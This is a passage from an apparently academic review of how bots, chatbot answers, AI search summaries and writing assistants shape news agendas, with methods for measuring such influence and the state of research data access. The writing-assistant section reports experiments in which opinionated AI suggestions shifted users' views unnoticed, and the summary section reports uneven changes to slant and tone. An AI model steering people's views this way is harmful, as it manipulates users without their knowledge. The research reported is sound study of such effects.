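Cues from Twitter depend on a different belief, that the people posting are real. A reader doesn't need to trust any of the 200 accounts complaining about the hospital, provided they seem to be 200 separate patients. If she learned that one person was running them all with software, she could no longer infer much from their number about what patients think. Bots that pass as people should therefore have much the same effect as people, and openly labelled bots should have less. The published summary of the cue experiments reports no test of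 either.

Readers seem to need much less trust to absorb a factual claim. The invented sponsor on Focus Online had no reputation, yet it had about 70 percent as much effect on readers' knowledge of crime as the site's own news, though it had the advantage of appearing on a page those readers had chosen to visit. *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* similarly reports that coverage from unfamiliar local and foreign news sources, once people had seen it, influenced opinions about as much as established outlets' coverage of the same issues. Readers judged the unknown sources charitably and didn't trust the familiar ones very much.

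But people tended to avoid the unknown sources when they could, which limited the sources' influence more than any resistance to their content did. A machine-written news site probably faces the same obstacle.

Content can crowd out other topics even if people don't trust it. The Olympics displaced earthquakes from the news without persuading anyone that sport mattered more. Automated posts could similarly push complaints about rent down a feed, even if every user recognised the posts as junk. But they would crowd out rent only if they took up attention that users would otherwise have given to it, and users may scroll quickly past posts they recognise as junk.

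In the hospital example, the voter reads about the waiting times in a local paper that she has probably known for years. She never sees the bots, so she doesn't have to trust them. If automated complaints led the paper to run the story, the story would influence her about as much as if real patients had complained.

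## AI answers, summaries and writing tools as a direct route to readers

The voter in the hospital example may not read the local paper. If she asks a chatbot what is going on in her city, the answer might put hospital waits first even though no editor ranked them there. Reporters probably wrote the articles the chatbot drew on, but the chatbot picked a few out of thousands, kept some of their points and wrote the text she reads.

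When an AI tool picks articles about the hospital rather than rents, it affects which topic stands out to readers. If its summary keeps the shortage of nurses but drops the 11-hour wait, it also affects which aspect of that topic stands out. Whether it calls the waits a "crisis" or "delays" affects the framing.

A voter who asks a chatbot about a hospital has already chosen the topic, which limits the chatbot's influence over that choice. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions about the news, while 35 percent use them to get the latest news. Much of a chatbot's influence is therefore likely to be on what stands out within a topic the reader picked.

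The same is often true in public threads on X, where users can ask Grok to reply under a post and everyone reading the thread sees the answer. *@GrokSet* (2026) found that people mostly did this during political disputes and breaking news, so the argument had usually started before Grok replied.

### How many people get news this way

In a Reuters Institute survey, 10 percent of people said they use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, and only 1 percent called it their main source. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Most of the growth was in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports no increase in the UK or the United States.

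Pew did find an increase in the United States, where 15 percent of adults said in August 2026 that they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent a year earlier, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). The two surveys are compatible if many of the new users consult a chatbot less than once a week. In Britain, a survey by the regulator Ofcom found that one in five people used AI to access news, as reported by Ponsford (2026).

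Only 8 percent of American adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 elections, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

Summaries above search results reach far more people, since nobody has to ask for them. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77 percent of American adults say they see them at least sometimes. Many of those summaries have nothing to do with the news. According to the Reuters Institute, Google restricts them for searches about breaking stories but shows them for background questions. Lieb (2025) found in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that people are less likely to click on a link when a summary appears, so whatever the summary leaves out is easier to miss.

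People who use chatbots for news are younger than average and unusually keen on news. Nineteen percent of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7 percent of those who are not very interested. Keen readers have plenty of other sources, which probably limits how much a chatbot can change their priorities.

### The *Washington Post* experiment

*The Washington Post* tested an AI search tool on some of its readers from October 1 to November 7, 2024, before launching it. The *Post* randomly assigned each of these readers to one of two groups the first time they searched its site. One group of 26,639 readers saw the usual list of articles. The other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five *Post* articles.

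In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of all 37,561 readers. They used software to sort the newspaper's archive into 58 topics and estimated how much of each article was about each topic. Each article a reader opened counted as one unit of consumption, divided among its topics. Each AI answer that appeared on the screen also counted as one unit.

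| Measure | Usual search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Units consumed per reader | 1.36 | 2.48 |
| Units on the 14 most widely read topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Units on the other 44 topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Readers reached by an item mainly about a widely read topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |

Readers who got AI answers consumed 69 percent more information on the widely read topics, so they had more in common with one another. They also consumed 95 percent more on everything else, so the widely read topics fell from about half of the total to 46 percent. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI search can spread attention over more topics while increasing the information readers have in common.

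Most of the increase came from counting the answers as consumption. Readers with AI answers opened only 6 percent more articles and spent 13 percent more time on the site, yet their measured consumption rose by 82 percent. If only opened articles count, the widely read topics reached 35.1 percent of these readers, compared with 36.9 percent of the other group. The records include when an answer appeared but not whether anyone read it.

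Lee and colleagues also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, giving every article equal weight even if the answer took four sentences from a story about the hospital and only one from a story about nurses' pay. Averaging up to five articles can make an answer seem to cover more topics than it does. This can't explain the whole result, because the articles that readers opened also shifted towards less popular topics, and the main findings held when the researchers measured the answers in other ways. But when they looked at articles alone, they couldn't detect any change in how widely individual readers spread their attention.

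The setting was also unusually safe because the AI could draw only on the *Post*'s own archive and couldn't cite an automated site or a rival paper. Every reader had chosen to search, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when someone asks a chatbot for the day's news. The test also took place around a presidential election, when a few topics dominate the news more than usual.

The *Post* ran the random assignment itself, and the groups differed slightly before their first search, though adjusting for this barely changed the results. The experiment shows that AI answers changed the mix of topics people saw, by about four percentage points for the most popular ones. It doesn't show whether readers' concerns also changed, because nobody asked them which problems they considered important.

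### Which outlets and topics the answers favour

An AI service that searches the whole web has to choose which outlets to cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 models in spring 2025. Nine percent of the citations were to news outlets. Twenty outlets received 67.3 percent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and Reuters alone received 22.8 percent. The top 20 outlets received 31.9 percent of news citations from Google's models and 28.5 percent of those from the models of Perplexity, an AI search company.

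At least 89.7 percent of each company's news citations went to outlets that Yang classed as high-quality, so an unknown automated site would have had trouble getting into these answers by publishing more articles. Most news citations went to outlets in the centre, but the models cited left-leaning outlets far more than right-leaning ones, which received at most 1.2 percent. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias, but that is hard to judge without knowing how much relevant reporting each group of outlets had published.

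Quality and popularity don't guarantee that AI answers will use a news source. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI services. Its report *Revealed* (2026) found that ChatGPT used *The Guardian* in 58 percent of its answers and the BBC in none, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5 percent. *The Guardian* had licensed its work to OpenAI, whereas the BBC had tried to block AI companies. IPPR campaigns for AI companies to pay publishers, but a contract or a block is a plausible reason for such a large difference. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that an AI information service in Iceland never cited the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers based on web searches.

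*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) compares how concentrated AI citations and web traffic are among outlets in up to 76 countries. It uses a standard index that adds up the squares of the outlets' percentage shares. Two outlets with 50 percent each score 5,000 (50² + 50²), and an 80–20 split scores 6,800. In the median country, the index was 1.23 times as high for Grok's citations as for traffic, and 2.08 times as high for Gemini's. Some of this added concentration may be unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources.

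The language of the question also mattered. When users asked in their country's own language, AI services cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Russia and China accounted for most of this difference. A government that controls large, established outlets may therefore get into AI answers more easily than someone who builds a thousand new websites, as the Pravda network tries to do.

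These audits counted outlets, but different outlets can cover the same story. If answers draw mainly on Reuters and the Associated Press, their topics will probably resemble those of newspapers that rely on the same agencies. An AI service would then mostly pass on an existing agenda rather than create its own.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) includes a small test of which topics ChatGPT chose when asked for news stories from March 2025. Of 30 stories, six were about the broken ceasefire in Gaza, and three each were about a moon landing, a volcanic eruption in Indonesia and a Nintendo game. Most of the stories changed when the researchers asked again on another day, and the choice of topic had no apparent connection with the user's politics.

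Newspapers influence the public partly by returning to a topic for weeks. If current chatbots vary as much as the older model did, they are unlikely to push many people towards the same concern. Thirty stories from that model are not enough to show whether they do. Researchers could put the same open question to several services thousands of times a day, rank the topics in the answers and compare them with that day's front pages.

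### How often the answers get the news wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, organised the largest audit. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers.

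Broadcasters compete with these services, so they may have been strict judges. In the BBC's part of the audit, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in the first study to 37 percent in the second, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC.

AI tools do better when the article is already open in the browser. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, had the AI tools in three web browsers summarise 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets. The articles supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The rest contained material that couldn't be checked against the article, often added background. A language model checked the sentences, after the researchers had compared its judgements with people's.

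The two audits disagree less than they appear to, because the EBU scored whole answers and Xia and colleagues scored individual sentences. A summary had about ten sentences. If each sentence had a 2.5 percent chance of contradicting the article, independently of the others, about 22 percent of summaries would contain at least one contradiction. The true figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same summaries.

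For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions repeatedly over ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some gave old figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied across the whole country.

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

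A chatbot's answer can make a topic more salient whether or not the answer is accurate. The voter is still reading about the hospital whether the chatbot gives her the wrong waiting time or corrects a false rumour. A dropped qualification is more likely to affect the attribute agenda, because it removes one aspect of the story and leaves the others more prominent.

### Summaries that change the tone

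A summary can be accurate and still frame a story differently. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four models on news interviews and product reviews, and most changed the framing in about 15 percent of cases. In the news interviews, changes from negative to neutral were about as common as the reverse. The models included GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

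When the summaries in the newer browser study changed an article's emotional tone, they usually made it calmer. They reduced anger in 56.1 percent of the articles that expressed it and added it to 2.3 percent of those that didn't. They reduced fear less often, in 21.2 percent of the articles that expressed it, and added it to 11.7 percent of those that didn't.

The summaries also weakened political slant, but unevenly. They toned down 41.2 percent of articles favourable to Republicans and 22.6 percent of articles hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect differences in how views were expressed in the original articles. Microsoft's Edge browser toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. The other two browsers didn't show this difference.

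If bots stir up anger about the hospital and the local paper prints an angry story, people who read only a summary would probably get the topic with less of the anger. That would change the attribute agenda in the text, but the study didn't test the effect on readers. A calm summary might make someone worry less about the hospital, or they might take the summary more seriously because it seems less biased.

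### Writing assistants and borrowed words

Writing tools can influence the people who write posts as well as those who read them. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant built on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to suggest sentence continuations that favoured one side. Independent judges found that these posts leaned towards the assistant's side. The writers' answers in a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

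Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues got similar results with more than 2,500 people on issues such as the death penalty in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them made no detectable difference. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing changed their views more than similar ones read as a fixed text.

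These experiments measured opinion, and the researchers chose the topic for everyone, so the results don't show whether the death penalty became more important to anyone. The suggestions may have made certain aspects of it stand out, which would be an attribute effect, but the comparison with fixed text suggests that this wasn't the whole explanation. To test salience, researchers could ask people to write to their city council about whatever worried them, have the assistant keep suggesting the hospital, and ask them a week later what they thought the city's biggest problem was.

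An assistant of this kind could still affect the agenda through other readers. A hundred people who accept its suggestions will post similar points from their own accounts, and there would be no basis for a bot detector to flag those accounts. A reporter who called these people would find that they are real and that some of them now sincerely hold the view.

Words that language models use unusually often have also become more common in human speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, 2024) analysed transcripts of academic talks on YouTube and found that the use of words such as "delve" increased abruptly after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had edited. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) reduced that problem by using unscripted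 podcasts about science and technology. It still found a moderate rise in words associated with AI, but no consistent change in their synonyms.

This is evidence about style, since someone who picks up "delve" from a chatbot can keep talking about the same subjects as before. It does suggest that people absorb habits from machine text without meaning to, but a preference for a word is much easier to pick up than concern about an issue such as hospitals.

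### Whether labels make a difference

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants found headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect.

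Readers can still be persuaded by a message when they know an AI wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages shifted support by almost ten percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference to that shift, although nearly everyone believed the label.

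People may even defer to text that openly comes from an AI. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, asked 1,000 people to rate political headlines. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, and their own accuracy ratings followed it closely. The number of likes had no detectable effect. Despite the paper's title, ratings from Ground News, a service that classifies outlets' political bias, on average raised perceived accuracy slightly more than ChatGPT's verdicts did.

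None of these experiments measured whether a label changes how important a topic seems. A reader can doubt a labelled story about the hospital and still think about the hospital afterwards. Labels might matter more for groups of automated accounts, because their influence depends on being mistaken for separate people.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who publishes AI-generated text to disclose that it is AI-generated if the text is meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. AI companies must also mark their systems' output so that software can detect it, although EU lawmakers agreed in May to give systems already on the market until December 2 to comply.

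The disclosure rule exempts text that a person has reviewed, as long as someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper could therefore use AI to write its story about the hospital, have an editor check it and print it without a label.

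## How researchers measure one agenda's influence on another

A researcher who suspects that bots put a hospital in the news usually has only a record of who published what, and when. Researchers usually turn that record into two series of numbers, showing how much attention the bots and the newspapers gave the hospital over time, and check whether the newspapers' attention tends to follow the bots'. The researcher makes choices at every step, and some can change the result.

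### From posts to daily numbers

The COVID-19 study by Duan and colleagues used the whole procedure. They collected about 1.66 million English-language tweets from March to May 2020 that matched a list of 181 keywords. They also collected 50,356 articles from six American news outlets, using the same list without slang and misspellings, which journalists would seldom use. They excluded 646 Twitter accounts that belonged to news organisations, because a newspaper's own tweets might have seemed to predict its articles.

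They then classified the accounts with Botometer, a program that examines more than 1,000 features of an account's profile and activity and scores it from 0 to 1. They counted an account as a bot if it scored at least 0.7.

Duan and colleagues sorted the texts by subject using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Such a model might group "ward", "nurse" and "waiting" because they often appear in the same post, and estimate that 70 percent of an article belongs to that group and 30 percent to another. Researchers choose the number of groups and name them. The team chose 50 after comparing models of different sizes. Four of them read the typical words and sample texts for each group, and they threw out 17 groups that were irrelevant, not in English or impossible to interpret.

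Chen and colleagues instead used a dictionary of more than 1,400 keywords for each election they studied, and gave each headline the topic that most of its keywords belonged to. They checked the results against labels from paid online workers. The dictionary's labels matched a worker's about as often as two workers' labels matched each other. A dictionary is easier to check than a topic model, but it can easily miss subjects that nobody expected, which may include those invented by bots.

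The correlation also depends on how broadly topics are defined. In coverage of Trump in 2020, the correlation between groups of outlets averaged 0.95 for broad topics but 0.54 for individual keywords. The outlets gave subjects similar priority but wrote about different people and events within them.

Finally, researchers add up each group's attention to each topic by hour, day or week. Duan and colleagues had 92 daily values per topic for each of five groups: bots, other Twitter users, and conservative, centrist and liberal outlets. Some researchers count items, while others, including Harder and colleagues in their Belgian election study, use each topic's share of the total. With shares, a big story about a plane crash lowers hospitals' share even if newspapers print as many hospital stories as before.

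Two series that both rise for three months will look related, whatever caused each to rise. Researchers therefore often remove steady trends by analysing day-to-day changes instead of levels.

### Rank correlation and cross-lagged correlation

The simplest comparison ignores time. Rank correlation measures how similarly two groups order the same topics:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of topics and d is the difference between a topic's two ranks. Suppose bots and newspapers rank five topics the same way, except that the bots put the hospital second and rents third, and the newspapers reverse those two. Those two topics each differ by one place, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. ρ ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

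Cross-lagged correlation adds a second point in time. The researcher compares the bots' agenda in week one with the newspapers' in week two, and then the newspapers' in week one with the bots' in week two. If the first correlation is 0.8 and the second 0.5, the bots' agenda probably changed first. But if the agendas hardly change from week to week, both correlations will be high even if neither side influences the other. Up to 2019, cross-lagged correlation was the most common test in studies of how outlets influence one another.

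### The two-series regression

A regression can take the newspapers' own past into account. Let y(t) be the number of newspaper articles about the hospital on day t, and x(t) the number of bot posts about it:

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + error

The constant a sets the baseline, b measures how much yesterday's articles carry over into today's, and c measures how much yesterday's bot posts add to the prediction once yesterday's articles are known. The error is the part of today's coverage that the equation doesn't predict.

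Researchers then test whether c = 0. If it is, knowing what the bots posted yesterday doesn't improve the forecast. If the estimate of c is so far from zero that chance alone would produce one at least that far away less than 5 percent of the time, they reject c = 0 and say that the bots "Granger-cause" the articles, after the economist Clive Granger. The name is misleading, because the test only concerns prediction. Researchers usually swap x and y and repeat the test, and they may find that each series helps predict the other.

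Failing to reject c = 0 doesn't prove that the bots had no influence, because ninety-two days may be too few to detect a small effect.

Duan and colleagues extended the equation to five groups, with one equation per group for each topic. Each equation used the previous day's values for all five groups. Harder and colleagues added a separate baseline for each issue, because labour got more attention than defence throughout the campaign.

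An impulse response shows how long the effects of a burst in one series would last if the equation correctly described cause and effect. Suppose b is 0.5 and c is 0.02, and bots publish 100 extra posts on Monday. The equation predicts two extra articles on Tuesday (0.02 × 100), one on Wednesday (0.5 × 2), half an article on Thursday and so on, for a total of about four. If the articles lead to more bot posts, a second equation adds those posts and the total grows. Researchers calculate these effects from past data, without making the bots post more and observing how newspapers respond.

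### Bots that lead without causing anything

The test can find influence where there is none when one event moves both series at different speeds. In an invented example, bots that scan official announcements post about hospital news within an hour, and newspapers report it the next morning without any journalist having seen the bots' posts.

| Day | Event at the hospital | Bot posts | Newspaper articles |
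|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | 10 | 2 |
| Tuesday | A ward closes | 110 | 2 |
| Wednesday | None | 10 | 8 |
| Thursday | None | 10 | 2 |
| Friday | The power fails | 110 | 2 |
| Saturday | None | 10 | 8 |

The regression fits these numbers perfectly with a = 1.4, b = 0 and c = 0.06. It predicts 1.4 + 0.06 × 110 = 8 articles after a day with 110 bot posts, and 2 articles after a day with 10. With several months of such data, the test would strongly reject c = 0, even though the newspapers would have printed the same articles if someone had switched off every bot on Monday.

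Hourly data wouldn't help, because the bots really do post before the newspapers publish. Adding the events to the equation wouldn't help either, because in this example the bots never post heavily without an event. Researchers would need days when the bots post heavily for no outside reason. If the bots had published 110 posts on a quiet Sunday and the newspapers had still printed two articles on Monday, that would have been evidence against the bots' apparent influence.

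Real bots often behave like the ones in the table, because many people build them to react quickly to news. Bots that remind users of a scheduled debate will even post before it starts, and so will seem to predict the coverage.

### What a bot detector gets wrong

In the example so far, researchers know which accounts are bots. Suppose instead that they rely on a detector that catches 80 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people, and that 50 of the 1,000 accounts they study are bots.

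| | Bots | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as bots | 40 | about 48 | about 88 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 902 | about 912 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flagged accounts belong to people, even though the detector is right about most accounts. There are 19 times as many people as bots, so the detector flags more people than bots even if it wrongly flags only a small share of the people and correctly flags most of the bots. If 20 percent of the accounts were bots, the same detector would flag 160 bots and 40 people, and four in five flags would be right.

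The error also inflates estimates of how common bots are. In this example, the detector flags 8.8 percent of accounts when 5 percent are bots. Duan and colleagues classed 8.98 percent of their accounts as bots. If their detector had made errors at these invented rates, the true share would have been about 5.3 percent.

A higher cutoff flags fewer people but misses more bots. If it caught 60 percent of bots and flagged 1 percent of people, about 30 of 40 flagged accounts would be bots. Duan and colleagues chose 0.7 over the more common 0.5 to flag fewer people. When they repeated the analysis at 0.5, which added 11,517 accounts, they got largely the same results. Both versions would still share any mistakes that Botometer made with high confidence.

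Bot detectors wrongly flag some people as bots, and which people they flag affects estimates of agenda-setting. If a detector flags people at random, their posts mostly add noise, and a real effect of bots will tend to look smaller than it is. But a detector is more likely to flag people who post constantly and share many links, and some of them are campaigners or press officers whose job is to get stories into the news. If newspapers follow the press officers, the "bot" series will predict coverage even though the actual bots didn't influence it.

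Accounts that write with language models cause the opposite problem. Duan and colleagues chose to study simpler bots, partly because they are easier to detect. A current model can vary its wording, answer questions and post at a human pace, which removes many of the signs that older detectors rely on. If the detector in the example caught only 20 percent of such bots, it would flag 10 bots and 48 people and count the other 40 bots as people. A researcher might then report that ordinary users had led the newspapers when bots had done it.

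Software that looks for machine-written text can't fully replace a bot detector. A 15-word post contains much less evidence than an article, and a real patient may have used a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. Missed bots also make comparisons over time unreliable, because a drop in detected bots may only mean that bots have become better at avoiding detection.

### The choice of time unit

Suppose bots start posting about the hospital at 9 a.m. on Monday and a news site picks up the subject at 11. In daily data, both happen on Monday. The regression uses Monday's bot posts to predict Tuesday's articles, so it misses the influence.

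Harder and colleagues used six-hour blocks because most issues would often have had no coverage in shorter ones. For newspapers and television, they used a one-day lag, since neither publishes every six hours.

Even the time of publication can be a matter of convention. Harder and colleagues counted newspapers as published at 1 a.m., when few people are reading them and news sites are mostly quiet. Counting them as published at 7 a.m. instead would shorten their typical lead over news sites, on stories the newspapers published first, by six hours to about two.

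### Testing many topics at once

A test at the 5 percent level gives a false positive one time in 20 when no effect exists. Duan and colleagues tested the relationship between bots and each of four other groups, in both directions, for 33 topics. That makes 264 tests, and about 13 of them would be significant by chance alone.

Of these, 99 tested whether bots predicted news coverage. Eight came out significant, where about five false alarms would be normal. None of the eight would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, or under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among reported results. However, all eight relationships were positive, and about half of any false alarms should have been negative. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain them, but the same pattern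 could appear if bots simply reacted to events before news outlets did.

Researchers can also reduce false alarms by accepting only results that recur. Chen and colleagues required a result to appear in at least 95 percent of randomly resampled versions of their data. They also repeated the test in 90-day windows, each starting one day after the last, and counted a topic only if three consecutive windows gave the same result. The resampling is a useful safeguard, but the three-window rule is weaker than it sounds because neighbouring windows share 89 of their 90 days and will usually give the same result anyway.

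Researchers may also run more tests than they publish. A team that tries daily and hourly data, two cutoffs and several topic models has many opportunities to find an apparent influence by chance. It can guard against this by publishing its choices before it sees the results.

### Designs that come closer to showing cause

Tracing single stories shows who covered an event first, which topic totals can't do. When Harder and colleagues applied both methods to the same campaign, the results were broadly similar, with some differences for newspapers and radio. In the regression on topic totals, newspapers followed other media and had hardly any influence on them. In the tracing, newspapers were first on 36 to 52 percent of the stories they shared with each of the other platforms. Radio looked influential in the regression but less so in the tracing.

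The researchers began with 864 stories and dropped the 450 that never spread beyond one platform. That is sensible for finding out which platform had a story first, but a study of bots would need to keep the stories that didn't spread. If bots push 200 stories and newspapers cover ten, a researcher who looks only at those ten will see bots leading the press every time. Tracing a story also requires a complete record. The accounts behind Turkey's fake trends deleted their posts within minutes, so anyone who collected the data a week later would have missed the posts that started the trends.

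A platform change can provide better evidence of cause. Suppose a platform suddenly disables many bots that had been posting about some local topics but not others. Newspapers had been printing 12 articles a week on each set of topics. Afterwards they print eight on the topics the bots had pushed and 11 on the rest. Coverage falls by four articles on the first set and by one on the second, so losing the bots reduces coverage of their topics by an estimated three articles a week.

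This comparison, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of removing those bots at that time, assuming both sets of topics would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption can fail if a platform removes bots just after an election or a scandal, when coverage of the topics the bots pushed would have fallen anyway. The platform may also suspend human campaigners along with the bots, or the bots' operators may return a week later with new accounts. Researchers can't choose the removal date, and they need the platform's list of disabled accounts, which it may not share.

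Bots and academic researchers often depend on the same API, a channel through which software exchanges data with a platform. A company that closes its API may disable the bots and end the researchers' measurements at the same time.

King and colleagues worked with willing news outlets to randomise publication. This method separates the effect of the articles from the effect of other news. In the equivalent experiment for bots, researchers would have 200 fake accounts complain about hospitals in randomly chosen cities, then count the stories about hospitals in local papers.

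That experiment would identify the effect almost perfectly, but it would be hard to justify. The researchers would deceive journalists and readers who had not agreed to take part, and break most platforms' rules on fake accounts. If the campaign worked, it would change what a city's residents worried about, perhaps drawing their attention away from a more serious problem, and an apology afterwards might not undo that.

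Researchers could test parts of the path more safely. They could show consenting journalists a simulated feed, add automated reposts to randomly chosen topics and ask which stories they would pursue. This would show how the reposts affect which stories journalists first choose, but not whether editors would approve those stories or other outlets would copy them. Researchers could also buy ordinary advertising for randomly chosen true complaints, with the patients' permission. This would measure how visibility affects real newsrooms, without creating the false impression that hundreds of people were complaining.

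### What data researchers can get in 2026

Most of the Twitter studies would be difficult to repeat today. X ended its free API for academic researchers in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

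The European Union has tried to reopen access by law. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and provides two routes. The first covers public data, such as posts and like counts, which researchers request from the platform itself. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and show that they need the data to study "systemic risks", according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Effects on elections count as such a risk, but a campaign about one city's hospital might be harder to classify as one.

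The public route has worked unevenly. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, describes inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data in the route's first year. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission has also fined X €120 million for breaking the EU's transparency rules. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the effort to overturn the fine.

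The second route, open since October 2025, covers data that platforms don't publish, which could be far more useful for studying agenda-setting. With records of what each user was shown, researchers could count the people who saw a hashtag but wrote nothing, which they can't do by counting posts. Researchers have also asked for data on the platforms' own experiments, in which a company tries a feature on only some users. These could provide ready-made randomised tests of how ranking affects attention.

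National regulators, not the platforms, decide who gets this data. Applicants must also belong to a research institution and promise to make their results freely available to the public (European Commission, 2025). Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), which summarizes a talk by the data researcher Katrin Weller.

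The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and got its answer on February 19. The application failed on five of seven criteria, including proof of the applicants' status and of their data security. Inexperience explains little of this, since two members of the team had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure.

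Researchers who follow a topic across platforms need separate approval for each one. Smaller platforms and newspapers don't have to give researchers this access, although researchers can usually collect newspaper articles on their own. The access rules partly cover AI answers, because the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

Weller recommends combining official access with other methods, including data donation, in which users hand over their own records. A voter who donates her feed can also answer a survey, so researchers can compare what she saw with what she calls the city's biggest problem. Even a complete archive of posts would not allow this comparison. However, people who volunteer are unlikely to be typical, and their feeds would not show which posts came from bots.

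## What studies of bots, users and the press found

A few studies have tracked bots, ordinary users and news organisations during the same events and tested which raised each subject first. Most relied on Granger tests, so bots that react quickly to an event can seem to lead newspapers that would have covered it anyway. The studies examined what journalists, campaigns and Twitter users wrote, and none asked voters which problems they considered important.

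### News sites during the pandemic

In COVID-19 data from March to May 2020, Duan and colleagues classed about 9 percent of the Twitter accounts as bots. The bots posted almost six tweets each, compared with two for other users, so they posted a little over a fifth of the tweets. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets.

For each of 33 topics, the researchers tested whether more bot activity on one day predicted more coverage on the next. It did for eight, six of them at the liberal outlets MSNBC and HuffPost and two at the conservative outlets Fox News and Breitbart. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least that strong if bot activity did not predict coverage. The last column shows how long the estimated effect of a burst of bot posts lasted.

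| Outlets | Topic | p-value | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Dismissal of Captain Crozier | .002 | 4 days |
| Liberal | Availability of tests | .004 | 2 days |
| Liberal | Failure of Trump's response | .013 | 10 days |
| Liberal | Dogs and immunity | .015 | 10 days |
| Liberal | Experience of symptoms | .023 | 10 days |
| Liberal | Food and cooking | .025 | 10 days |
| Conservative | Racism and xenophobia | .031 | 10 days |
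| Conservative | Masks and personal hygiene | .038 | 10 days |

Bot activity didn't predict more coverage of any topic at *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which the study treated as centrist.

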